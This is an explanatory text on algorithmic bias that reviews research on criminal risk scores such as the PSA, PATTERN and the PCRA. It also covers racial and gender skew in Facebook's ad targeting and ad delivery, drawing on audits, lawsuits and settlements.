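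Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Judges' discretion therefore reduced one disparity, against the young, but added one against Black defendants. The finding does not by itself prove that judges acted on race, since people with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees but the score omits.

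### The Dane County trial

When a study measures the effect of a new law, something else may have changed at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Harvard researchers arranged one in Dane County, Wisconsin, for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half. The judge then chose between release on a signature and cash bail.

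Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, in 2023, covering 1,891 cases. Seeing the PSA had little effect on the judge's decisions overall, on existing racial differences in those decisions, or on whether defendants later missed court or committed new offences. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated risky.

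A later paper by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), examined whether decisions made with the PSA were more accurate. This is difficult to measure, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomising which cases came with a score gets around much of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 700 people in each. Of those released, 560 stay out of trouble in the half without the score and 590 in the half with it. Apart from chance differences, both halves should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the judge with the score must have imposed cash bail on 30 fewer of them.

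In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement. They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone, but could give only a range because it would have released some people whom the judge had not. The PSA's decisions were generally worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had its help. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on many people, and more often on non-white than on white defendants.

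The trial is the cleanest evidence available on whether seeing a score changes a judge's decisions, but it comes from one county, and 1,891 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The judge may also have already known most of the information the PSA uses, because age, charge and earlier convictions are in the case file.

### PATTERN and early release from federal prison

Judges in all these places could disregard the score, but federal prisoners have much less protection from a wrong one. Under the First Step Act of 2018, they can earn credits for taking part in approved programmes and work, and use them to move sooner to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk can generally use their credits. Those rated medium or high can earn credits too, but can use them only if they lower their rating or persuade a warden to make an exception.

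The rating comes from PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Justice Department introduced in 2019. It has separate scales for men and women. For each sex, one scale estimates the risk of any new arrest or return to custody within three years of release, and another estimates the risk of a violent arrest in the same period. The inputs include age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. After public criticism, the department dropped two inputs in January 2020. One was the prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction, which can reflect how heavily the police patrolled the prisoner's neighbourhood. The other was whether the prisoner had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence.

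The First Step Act requires the department to review the tool every year. The review published in December 2021 found that scoring errors had put about 14,000 prisoners in the wrong risk category. It also found that PATTERN predicted differently by race, with the direction depending on the scale:

| Scale | Finding relative to white prisoners |
|---|---|
| General recidivism | Overpredicted for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners |
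| Violent recidivism | Underpredicted for some prisoners of colour |

PATTERN's general scale had a different fault from the one ProPublica reported. Black prisoners were arrested less often than white prisoners with the same score, so the scale failed the test Northpointe had relied on. A prisoner near the line between low and medium risk could spend months more in prison as a result.

The department corrected the errors and, in 2022, adopted a new version with different cut-offs between the risk levels. It estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk. Most of that increase came from a change in how much risk the department would accept, rather than from better prediction. Because the new cut-offs apply to everyone, they cannot make a given score represent the same likelihood of reoffending for each race. The department's next review, published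 in 2023, still found racial differences in prediction, again including both overestimates and underestimates of risk.

A federal risk score need not produce such differences. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people. In a sample of 34,794 offenders, they found little predictive bias, meaning that a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of a new arrest for Black and white offenders. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts, which own the tool, but Skeem had criticised such scores before. Her 2007 report for California's prisons, which Bradley cites in Loomis, found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there.

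Skeem and Lowenkamp left open the possibility that the PCRA could do harm. Black offenders scored higher on average, by 0.34 standard deviations, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cut-off that puts 20% of white offenders in the top category puts about 31% of Black offenders there. As with COMPAS, the harm depends on whether the top category brings a penalty or help.

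Both studies measured reoffending by arrests, so neither can exclude the possibility that uneven policing hid or created a bias.

### Scores compared with unaided judges

Defenders of risk scores say critics should ask whether the scores lead to better decisions than judges would make without them. They argue that if a county abandons its score, judges still have to predict who will reoffend, and judges have biases and bad days of their own.

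The strongest evidence for the defence comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers trained a model on the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They compared it with judges by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others, though they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The model picked the riskiest of them to jail until the share jailed matched that of stricter judges. The researchers then compared the crimes committed by those who remained free in each case.

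In a simulation of the whole city, using the model instead of the judges' decisions could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could have done so while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. The judges had released many of the people the model rated most dangerous and jailed others who posed little risk.

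These results are a good answer to the claim that removing scores would leave a fair system, but a weaker defence of the scores that courts actually use. The New York model was a research model with far more flexibility than a nine-item points system, and in Dane County the PSA alone did worse than the judge. Also, nobody tried the New York policy on real defendants. The simulation lets the model decide, whereas judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the advice in some cases, ignored it in others and gradually went back to their old habits. A county that buys a score should therefore compare judges who have the score with judges who don't.

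The comparison also depends on what counts as a good decision. Virginia's judges look worse than the score if the only aim is to prevent crime, but not necessarily if young offenders deserve some leniency. The comparison has little bearing on PATTERN, because no judge was predicting risk before the software was introduced. Congress created the credits and the risk test together, so the alternatives are a more accurate score, a different cut-off, or letting every eligible prisoner who earns the credits use them.

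## Facebook's ad targeting: what removing race as an option achieved

Facebook did not ask its users their race, but until 2020 it let advertisers choose an audience by a close proxy for it. Ad targeting means choosing who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook then decides which eligible people actually see it (ad delivery), which can add its own skew. Between 2016 and 2020, journalists and civil rights groups pushed Facebook into withdrawing the targeting options that referred to race. A 2019 settlement also made it remove sex, age and postcode from an algorithm that builds audiences for housing, job and credit ads. The original algorithm stayed available for other ads, so researchers could compare the two and measure what the removal had changed.

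### The housing ads of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. The ad targeted people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "ethnic affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference or limitation based on race, and the civil rights lawyer John Relman called the exclusion option "massively illegal".

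Facebook replied that its policies already banned discriminatory targeting and that an affinity was not a race. It also said advertisers had good reasons to exclude groups. For example, a company might show an English ad to everyone outside the Hispanic affinity group and compare the results with those of a Spanish version. *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (Egan, 2016), a post by Facebook's head of US public policy, defended the categories as a way for brands to reach multicultural audiences with more relevant ads. That is a reasonable argument for offering the categories to companies that sell products such as shampoo, but it does not justify offering them to landlords.

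In February 2017 Facebook promised to reject housing, job and credit ads that used racial categories, and to make advertisers certify that their other housing, job and credit ads were lawful. ProPublica checked in November by buying dozens of ads for fictional rentals. The reporters excluded African Americans, Jews, mothers of high school children, people interested in wheelchair ramps and other groups from seeing them. Facebook approved every ad, all but one within three minutes. One ad was targeted only by location, at Brooklyn postcodes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white. Facebook had meanwhile renamed the racial category "multicultural affinity" and moved it from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors".

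Facebook blamed a technical failure and said its system had flagged millions of other ads. Within days it suspended advertisers' ability to exclude people by race, as Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017) reported. Advertisers could still use racial categories to include people in ordinary ads.

These tests showed which ads Facebook would accept, but didn't measure how often landlords tried to exclude protected groups. There is some evidence that real advertisers did so, though nobody has published a count. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, a study by Zang in the journal Technology Science, reports that investigators for Washington State's attorney general spent 20 months on the platform and found actual ads that excluded these groups.

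### How Facebook inferred an affinity

Facebook assigned affinities by comparing a user's behaviour with that of people already in the group. It mainly used the pages and posts the user had liked or otherwise engaged with. A spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that the company also used data from outside the app, such as purchase history and the devices people used.

Some of the pages that indicated race were obvious and others were not. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, used a Facebook tool that showed how much more popular each page was with an affinity group than with users in general. The page for WaveBuilder, a hair-care line for a style worn mostly by Black men, was 212 times as popular among men aged 20 to 24 with a Black affinity as among users in general. But the distinctive pages also included those of the shop chain Champs Sports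 and the soap brand Irish Spring. Someone listing racial proxies to ban would probably think of hair products but not soap.

### Selecting by race without a race option

Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, examined the three ways an advertiser could choose an audience: by picking attributes, by uploading a list of people, or by asking Facebook to find people similar to those on a list. They concluded that all three allowed highly discriminatory ads, even without the use of a sensitive attribute. They therefore proposed judging an ad by the audience it selects rather than by the options the advertiser ticks:

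$$r=\frac{\text{share of the group that is targeted}}{\text{share of everyone else that is targeted}},\qquad \text{disparity}=\max\left(r,\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Both shares cover only people to whom the ad is relevant. If a rental ad targets 10% of Black house hunters and 40% of other house hunters, *r* is 0.25 and the disparity is 4. The researchers suggested treating any disparity above 1.25 as discriminatory, which is 1 divided by the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

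Uploaded lists were the simplest way around a ban on racial categories. Facebook let advertisers upload names, phone numbers and other details, which it matched to accounts. North Carolina publishes its voter records, including the race each voter reports. Speicher and colleagues uploaded the records of 10,000 randomly chosen Black voters, and Facebook turned the list into an audience of 6,300 users. They showed no ads, but an advertiser could have targeted those users, or done the same with a list of white voters, without giving Facebook any information about race.

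Advertisers could also use interests as a proxy for ethnicity. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups sued Facebook after placing their own test ads. By then Facebook was blocking exclusions by race, but the groups and ProPublica could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

### The March 2019 settlement

A year later Facebook settled this lawsuit and four other legal actions. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out the new rules for housing, employment and credit ads:

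- Advertisers must use a separate portal, where they cannot target by age, sex, multicultural affinity or any option that appears related to a protected trait.
- They cannot target by postcode, and any area they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles.
- The tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers may no longer consider sex, age, religious views, postcode or similar information.

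ProPublica reported that the portal offered a few hundred interest categories instead of several thousand, and that Facebook paid about $5 million, mostly for the plaintiffs' legal costs. Facebook did not concede that its ads had been discriminatory. It had argued in court that advertisers alone were responsible for whom they targeted, and that federal law shielded it from liability. It had also defended age targeting in job ads as accepted industry practice. On the day of the settlement, it said it had not seen the explicit discrimination that civil rights groups feared, although ProPublica had collected dozens of job ads that excluded women, workers over 40 or other protected groups.

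The rules made deliberate exclusion harder, but Facebook did not always enforce them. In May 2020 a Wisconsin health care agency advertised for care workers on Facebook, aiming the ad at people with an African American affinity and excluding anyone over 54. Facebook removed the ad when The Markup, a news organisation, asked about it, but would not explain how it had got through. On 11 August 2020, a week after that inquiry, Facebook announced it was retiring the multicultural affinity categories for all ads. It described the change as part of an effort to "simplify and streamline" its options, according to The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020).

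### Testing Special Ad Audiences

With a tool called Lookalike Audiences, an employer could upload a list of its staff, and Facebook would return the users who most resembled them. The smallest audience available in the United States is 1% of the population, or about 2.3 million people. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored the fields named in the settlement.

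Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They made lists of 10,000 New York voters, each with either a known mix of men and women or people from a single age group. They used each version to build an audience from each list, then showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. A job ad would have been more realistic, but Facebook would not have allowed the ordinary tool for one. Facebook then reported the sex and age of the people who saw each ad.

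| Source list | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |
| Aged 18–24 | Average age about 22 | Average age about 22 |
| Aged 65 and over | Average age about 63 | Average age about 57 |

Deleting the attributes raised the share of men reached with the all-female list from about 4% to about 9%. But an employer with an all-female staff would still have reached about ten women for every man. Facebook's delivery system also influenced these figures, since a list that was half men produced a lookalike audience that was about 70% men. Because that skew favoured men, it cannot explain why the all-female list reached so few of them.

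Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They built audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then checked how many people each audience contained from two much larger lists, one of Black people and one of white people. In one example, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on the large white list. It estimated a reach of 397,000 for a lookalike audience, and 360,000 when the researchers excluded everyone on that list. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000, or 46%. The results for all four audiences were as follows.

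| Source list | Audience | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The adjusted tool was no better on race. When the researchers repeated the test with other random lists, Special Ad audiences built from white voters were as skewed as the lookalike ones, and those built from Black voters were slightly more skewed. These figures cover only the North Carolina voters on the large lists. Most people in each audience probably lived elsewhere, and nobody knows their racial make-up.

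The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, of which Facebook matched 11,000 to users, and built a Special Ad audience from them. A generic job ad shown to this audience reached 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from 11,000 random users. Facebook's workforce was 63% male at the time, so the tool may have exaggerated the imbalance, but the matched addresses may not have been typical of the staff, and this was a single test of one employer.

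Sapiezynski and colleagues thought the skew was to be expected from an algorithm with so much other information about each user. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly.

### Why the skew survived

Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men like each of a set of pages, and that among people of the same sex, liking one page is unrelated to liking another. A guess at a user's sex based on one page will be right 60% of the time. Guessing that users who like most of the pages are women and the rest are men will be right about 85% of the time with 25 pages and about 98% with 101. Real likes are correlated, so each adds less information, but Facebook has far more than 101 facts about most users.

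The algorithm can produce the skew without guessing anyone's sex. It identifies what the people on the list have in common. If they are all women, much of what separates them from other users will be behaviour that is more common among women. The tool then keeps only the 1% of the population most similar to them, who are likely to share many of those habits. Deleting the field for sex leaves the data on those habits in place.

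In January 2021, Zang used Facebook's Special Ad Audiences tool to build audiences from lists of Black voters in North Carolina, then compared them with a sample containing equal numbers of Black and white voters. Of the people who appeared in both, 76% were Black. When the source list contained only Black voters from postcodes with a Black majority, the share was 12 percentage points higher, although the tool was not supposed to use postcodes. Zang could not see which data the tool used, but suggested that friendships might matter, since most Americans' friends are of their own race.

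The tool did not reproduce every skew. In 2021, lookalike audiences built from Asian voters were at least 68% Asian when compared with a sample that was one-third Asian, but Special Ad audiences were only 36% to 44% Asian, down from 44% to 67% a year earlier. Facebook may have changed the algorithm, but these estimates are also less reliable because the state has few Asian voters and Facebook rounds its numbers.

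A landlord who ticked a box to exclude Black users committed disparate treatment. An employer who used a Facebook tool to find good candidates from an uploaded list of mostly white staff may have caused only a disparate impact, perhaps without knowing it, because Facebook did not show advertisers the race of their audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggested withdrawing the tool for housing, job and credit ads, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to do so in a 2022 settlement reported by ProPublica.

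### The categories that replaced affinity

After August 2020, advertisers could still target people interested in "African-American Culture", except in housing, job or credit ads. Zang compared this category with the old one by measuring how many North Carolina voters on Facebook each could reach.

| Category | Black voters reached | White voters reached |
|---|---|---|
| "African American (US)", January 2020 | 43% (about 150,000) | 39% (about 428,000) |
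| "African-American Culture", January 2021 | 37% (about 142,000) | 8% (about 109,000) |

The replacement category picked out Black users better than the one Facebook had withdrawn. Of the Black and white voters reached, Black voters made up 26% under the old category and 57% under the new one. For other groups, the replacements did worse than the old categories. The old Hispanic category had reached more than twice as many Hispanic voters as others, but its replacement, "Hispanic American Culture", reached nearly three times as many non-Hispanic voters as Hispanic ones.

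Advertisers used the new options. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) examined ads shown to a paid panel of users between March and July 2021. Family Dollar, a discount chain, had targeted interests such as coupons together with the civil rights group NAACP, Black History Month and several Black fraternities. The reporters found no ads that appeared to break civil rights law. California's health department also appeared to be seeking Black users, and a public health campaign may have good reason to do so.

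The old category had probably been more accurate before 2020. When Speicher and colleagues uploaded their list of Black voters, Facebook estimated that 82.5% of the matched users were in the corresponding group, presumably the affinity category, since Facebook had no direct data on race. Matthew and colleagues also found a close link between affinity group and race or ethnicity when they bought ads for a federal careers website in August 2017. Ads aimed at people in their twenties in each affinity group mostly went to areas where more people of that race or ethnicity lived.

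The link was stronger in some places than others. In 2019, the number of users in their twenties with a Black affinity was 134% of the Black population of that age in states where slavery was legal in 1861, and 88% elsewhere. Matthew and colleagues attribute the difference to more distinctive online habits where Black people are a larger share of the population, though they could not test this directly. These totals don't measure how many people Facebook classified correctly, because users wrongly included can offset users wrongly left out.

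Because of these errors, an audit for discrimination that used the affinity category to infer race would have missed many Black users outside the South and counted some people who were not Black. But such an audit is impossible without any racial data. According to The Markup, an internal Facebook study reportedly found bias against users with an African American affinity. Facebook made adjustments but stopped further research, on the grounds that the category was not supposed to represent race.

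## Facebook's ad delivery: skew that advertisers did not ask for

Even if an employer aims a job ad at every adult in a state, Facebook's delivery software may show it mostly to men. The targeting rules of the 2019 settlement did not cover delivery, and may have made it more important, because an advertiser who cannot narrow an audience by sex, age or postcode leaves Facebook a larger group to choose from.

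Because Facebook kept this software secret, researchers studied it mainly by buying ads themselves.

### The ad auction

When Facebook has space for an ad on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers whose target audience includes that person. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook picks the ad with the highest "total value":

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

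The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click or a job application. An advertiser can instead set only a budget and let Facebook place the bids. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the ad will get that result. The quality score reflects how interesting or useful Facebook expects the person to find the ad.

An ad auction can turn a moderate difference in predictions into a much larger difference in delivery. Suppose an employer bids $10 per application, and Facebook's model gives a certain man a 2% chance of applying and a certain woman a 1% chance. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 20 cents in the man's auction and 10 cents in the woman's. If the best competing ad is worth 15 cents in both, the man sees the job ad and the woman does not. If all men were like this man and all women like this woman, no woman would see the ad, even though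 women were half as likely as men to apply.

Delivery can also be skewed when the predictions are equal. Suppose the model gives both people a 2% chance, so the job ad is worth 20 cents in each auction, but a clothes shop's ad is worth 25 cents in the woman's auction. The shop wins her auction, and the employer wins only the man's. Groups can also differ in how much time they spend on Facebook, which changes how many auctions there are for each group.

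### Arrest records and science careers

The best-known early evidence of skewed delivery came from Google. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 personal names on two websites that carried Google's ads. Many searches brought up ads from a company that sold public records, some neutral and others suggesting that the person had an arrest record. On one site, ads suggesting an arrest record appeared in 81 to 86% of searches for names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, compared with 23 to 29% for names such as Geoffrey and Emma. The company said it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, whatever the first name. Sweeney could not tell whether the company, Google's software or the public's clicking habits were responsible.

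Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, proposed a cause for another skew. They ran a Facebook ad offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries, and aimed it at both men and women over 18 in each. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2 million times, or 28% more views for men. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

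Women made up 54% of Facebook's American users and were more active than men, so a shortage of women could not explain the gap in how many men and women the ad reached. The gap also did not clearly depend on a country's scores on the World Bank's measures of women's education, work and equality. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of views, compared with 0.131%), so the software did not seem to be reacting to a lack of interest. But the click rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Facebook had chosen which women saw the ad. If it chose those most likely to click, their click rate is a poor guide to how other women would have responded.

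Lambrecht and Tucker thought the most likely cause was that women cost more to reach. Facebook's suggested bid averaged 45 cents, and was on average about five cents higher for women than for men. The premium was largest for women between 25 and 44. Shops may have good reason to pay it, since data from one online retailer showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, but it had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it may have lost the more expensive auctions for women.

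Similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women. The gap was largest on Instagram, with 9,595 views by men and 1,560 by women, though men also clicked more often there. Lambrecht and Tucker called their evidence about other advertisers' bids suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not see the auctions. They also tried to correct the skew by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rule against discrimination did not let employers exclude either sex.

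### Ads that differ in one feature

If price were the only cause of the skew, an ad's content would not affect who sees it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which they ran in sets of two or more. Ads in a set ran at the same time, with the same budget and targeting, and differed in one feature. If more men than women were online that day, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women, that affected every ad in the set equally. Any difference between the ads' audiences must then have come from how Facebook's system responded to the feature that differed.

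For many of the tests, the researchers built audiences from lists of a million random phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. The researchers used separate lists so that their ads would not bid against each other. They repeated some tests with all adults in the United States as the audience.

Facebook reported the sex of the people each ad reached, but the researchers had to infer race from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from one set of television regions and Black voters from another. Suppose the white voters in the audience all live around Raleigh and the Black voters all live around Charlotte. If Facebook reports that an ad reached 700 people in Raleigh and 300 in Charlotte, 30% of those people were Black. About 10% of the people reached were outside the chosen regions, so their race was unknown, but this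 share was much the same for every ad.

The first experiment varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This shift supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since a larger budget lets Facebook bid more and win more of the auctions to reach women, which are expensive.

Next, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and changed the content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. When they removed the headline, text and picture, leaving only a link to a bodybuilding or cosmetics website, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding link and 40% male for the cosmetics link. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew.

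Each run was skewed from the start, before many people could have reacted to the ad. In another test, the researchers let both ads run for six hours and then swapped their pictures. The make-up of the two audiences almost reversed soon afterwards, although men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

This suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures itself. To check, the researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares, but the files still contained the image data. When the target audience was all American adults, the people shown the invisible "male" pictures were close to 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "female" pictures. The visible versions gave almost the same results. In the smaller audiences built from phone numbers,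 the gap was about four percentage points, still too large to be chance.

People could not have responded differently to pictures they could not see, so Facebook must have processed the image files automatically and used the results to choose the audience. The experiment does not show what the software recognised in the pictures, and the software may still have based its predictions on how people had responded to similar pictures in the past.

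### Job and housing ads

Few people would object if a cosmetics ad went mostly to women, so Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each ad to real vacancies. For each job they used five pictures, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and budget, but some were shown to very different groups of people.

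| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

The higher price of showing ads to women cannot explain the differences in this table. It would push every ad towards men, but could not send lumber ads mostly to men and supermarket ads mostly to women when both faced the same competition. Price and content can act together, with price shifting the audience of all ads and content creating differences between them. Both could have affected the careers ad that Lambrecht and Tucker ran, but their effects cannot be separated using a single ad.

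The racial figures for the job ads are less certain than those for sex. The researchers report using only one assignment of Black and white voters to regions, so if people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, whatever their race, the result would look like a racial skew. They avoided this problem with the housing ads by running each one twice and swapping the regions the second time.

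The housing ads offered cheap and luxury homes to rent or buy. Although they had the same targeting and budget, some reached audiences that were over 72% Black and others reached audiences that were only 51% Black. The evidence of skew is this gap rather than the 72% itself, since a generic ad that linked to Google had a similar audience to the first group. More of the Black voters on the list may have been on Facebook, for example, or they may have been cheaper to reach. The researchers could not say which features of the ads were responsible for the gap, and they found little difference in delivery between men and women.

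These results come from ads that researchers wrote, often with deliberately stereotypical pictures. They show that an advertiser who targets everyone can reach an unrepresentative audience, but they don't show how skewed the average job or housing ad was.

### Jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could still argue that some of the skew was legitimate. If more men than women had worked in forestry, an ad for lumber jobs might reach more men because more of them were qualified. American employment law allows employers to select for skills a job requires, so this argument could matter in court.

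Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, answered the objection by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces had different gender ratios. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, according to a British pay report, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If Facebook chose who saw the ads only by their ability to do the work, the two ads should reach the same proportion of women.

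| Type of job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales assistant | Car dealers: 18% of sales staff | Jewellers: 62% of sales staff |

The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and the professional network LinkedIn in February 2021. The ads showed logos or offices instead of people, and the researchers told the platforms that these were job ads. They repeated each test with three audiences with roughly equal numbers of men and women. LinkedIn does not report the sex of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers built each audience from male voters in half of North Carolina's counties and female voters in the other half, then inferred sex from location.

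On Facebook, all nine tests found a statistically significant difference between the paired ads, in line with the gender makeup of the existing workforces. For example, the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad, and the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine differences could easily have been due to chance. The ninth was just large enough to be significant, but nine tests at the usual threshold have more than a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such result when no skew exists.

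These results do not rule out skew in LinkedIn's delivery, because the samples were small and LinkedIn withheld the location of about 30 to 45% of the views in the audience for which Imana and colleagues gave full counts. In that audience, women accounted for 49% of the views of the Domino's ad and 54% of the views of the Instacart ad, counting only people whose sex was known. With about 450 such views for each ad, the study could have missed a real difference of five points. But women accounted for a smaller share of the views of the jeweller's ad than of the car dealer's, the opposite of what one would expect if LinkedIn were reproducing the makeup of the existing workforces.

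The advertiser's choice of objective seems to increase the skew without being its only source. In these tests, the researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to respond to the ad, as most employers probably would. When they repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which aims only to show the ad to as many people as possible, the gaps became smaller but remained significant in at least two of the three tests for each type of job.

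The paired jobs make qualifications an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a difference in interest. Women may have preferred Instacart to Domino's for reasons unrelated to the skills required, and Facebook's model may have predicted that correctly. Even so, women who wanted to deliver pizza were less likely to see the ad.

In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a European research organisation, repeated the earlier US experiments on Facebook with European audiences and found a similar skew, as Imana and colleagues noted.

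### Ads for colleges

The same three researchers later adapted the method to race and higher education. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), they tested whether Meta reproduced that pattern when a college did not target by race.

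The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They ran ads for each college between April 2023 and April 2024, with a budget of $50 per ad, and aimed them at equal numbers of Black and white voters from North Carolina. The first set of ads had nearly identical text and showed a campus or logo. The second set used pictures from the colleges' own ads, with a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public one, because the colleges pictured those students most often.

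The table gives the share of Black people in the for-profit ad's audience minus their share in the public college ad's audience, in percentage points. Each cell has two results because the researchers repeated every test with the regions reversed.

| For-profit and public college | Black students at each | Gap with neutral ads | Gap with the colleges' own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 79% and 7% | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
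| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 29% and 2% | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 42% and 7% | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

All the differences were in the expected direction, and all but one (the gap of two points) were statistically significant. The gaps with neutral ads were modest compared with those for lumber and supermarket jobs, but the neutral ads differed in little except the name of the college and the website they linked to. Advertisers share responsibility for the wider gap with the colleges' own pictures because they chose the faces, although they did not choose to show those pictures to different audiences.

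Imana and colleagues' third set of ads included three for-profit universities, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, which the Department of Education listed as having faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. In one test, the audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The for-profit ad's audience had a larger share of Black people in all three pairs, and the difference was significant in two of them. These ads also used the colleges' own pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the college.

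Ads for for-profit colleges may harm the people who see them, whereas in the tests of job ads the harm came from not seeing one. Students at these colleges tend to default on loans more often and earn less afterwards than comparable students elsewhere. Meta's later system for correcting skew did not cover education ads, and the study became the basis of a lawsuit.

The colleges in each pair differed in some respects. For example, Black users may have been more familiar with Strayer, or more likely to know someone who had studied there. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing colleges without elite reputations and advertising outside the colleges' home states, but could not eliminate it. Familiarity could explain why Meta's model predicted more interest from Black users, but there would still be a disparity in who saw the ads.

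### Skew without a known cause

Researchers can use paired ads to prove that delivery depends on content when the advertiser's other choices are the same. They cannot tell from these tests which part of the system is responsible, because they see only how many people of each group an ad reached, not the bid, action rate or quality score in any auction. If the Domino's ad reached more men, the model may have predicted more applications from men, the quality score may have been higher for them, or Facebook's automatic bidding may have bid more to reach them.

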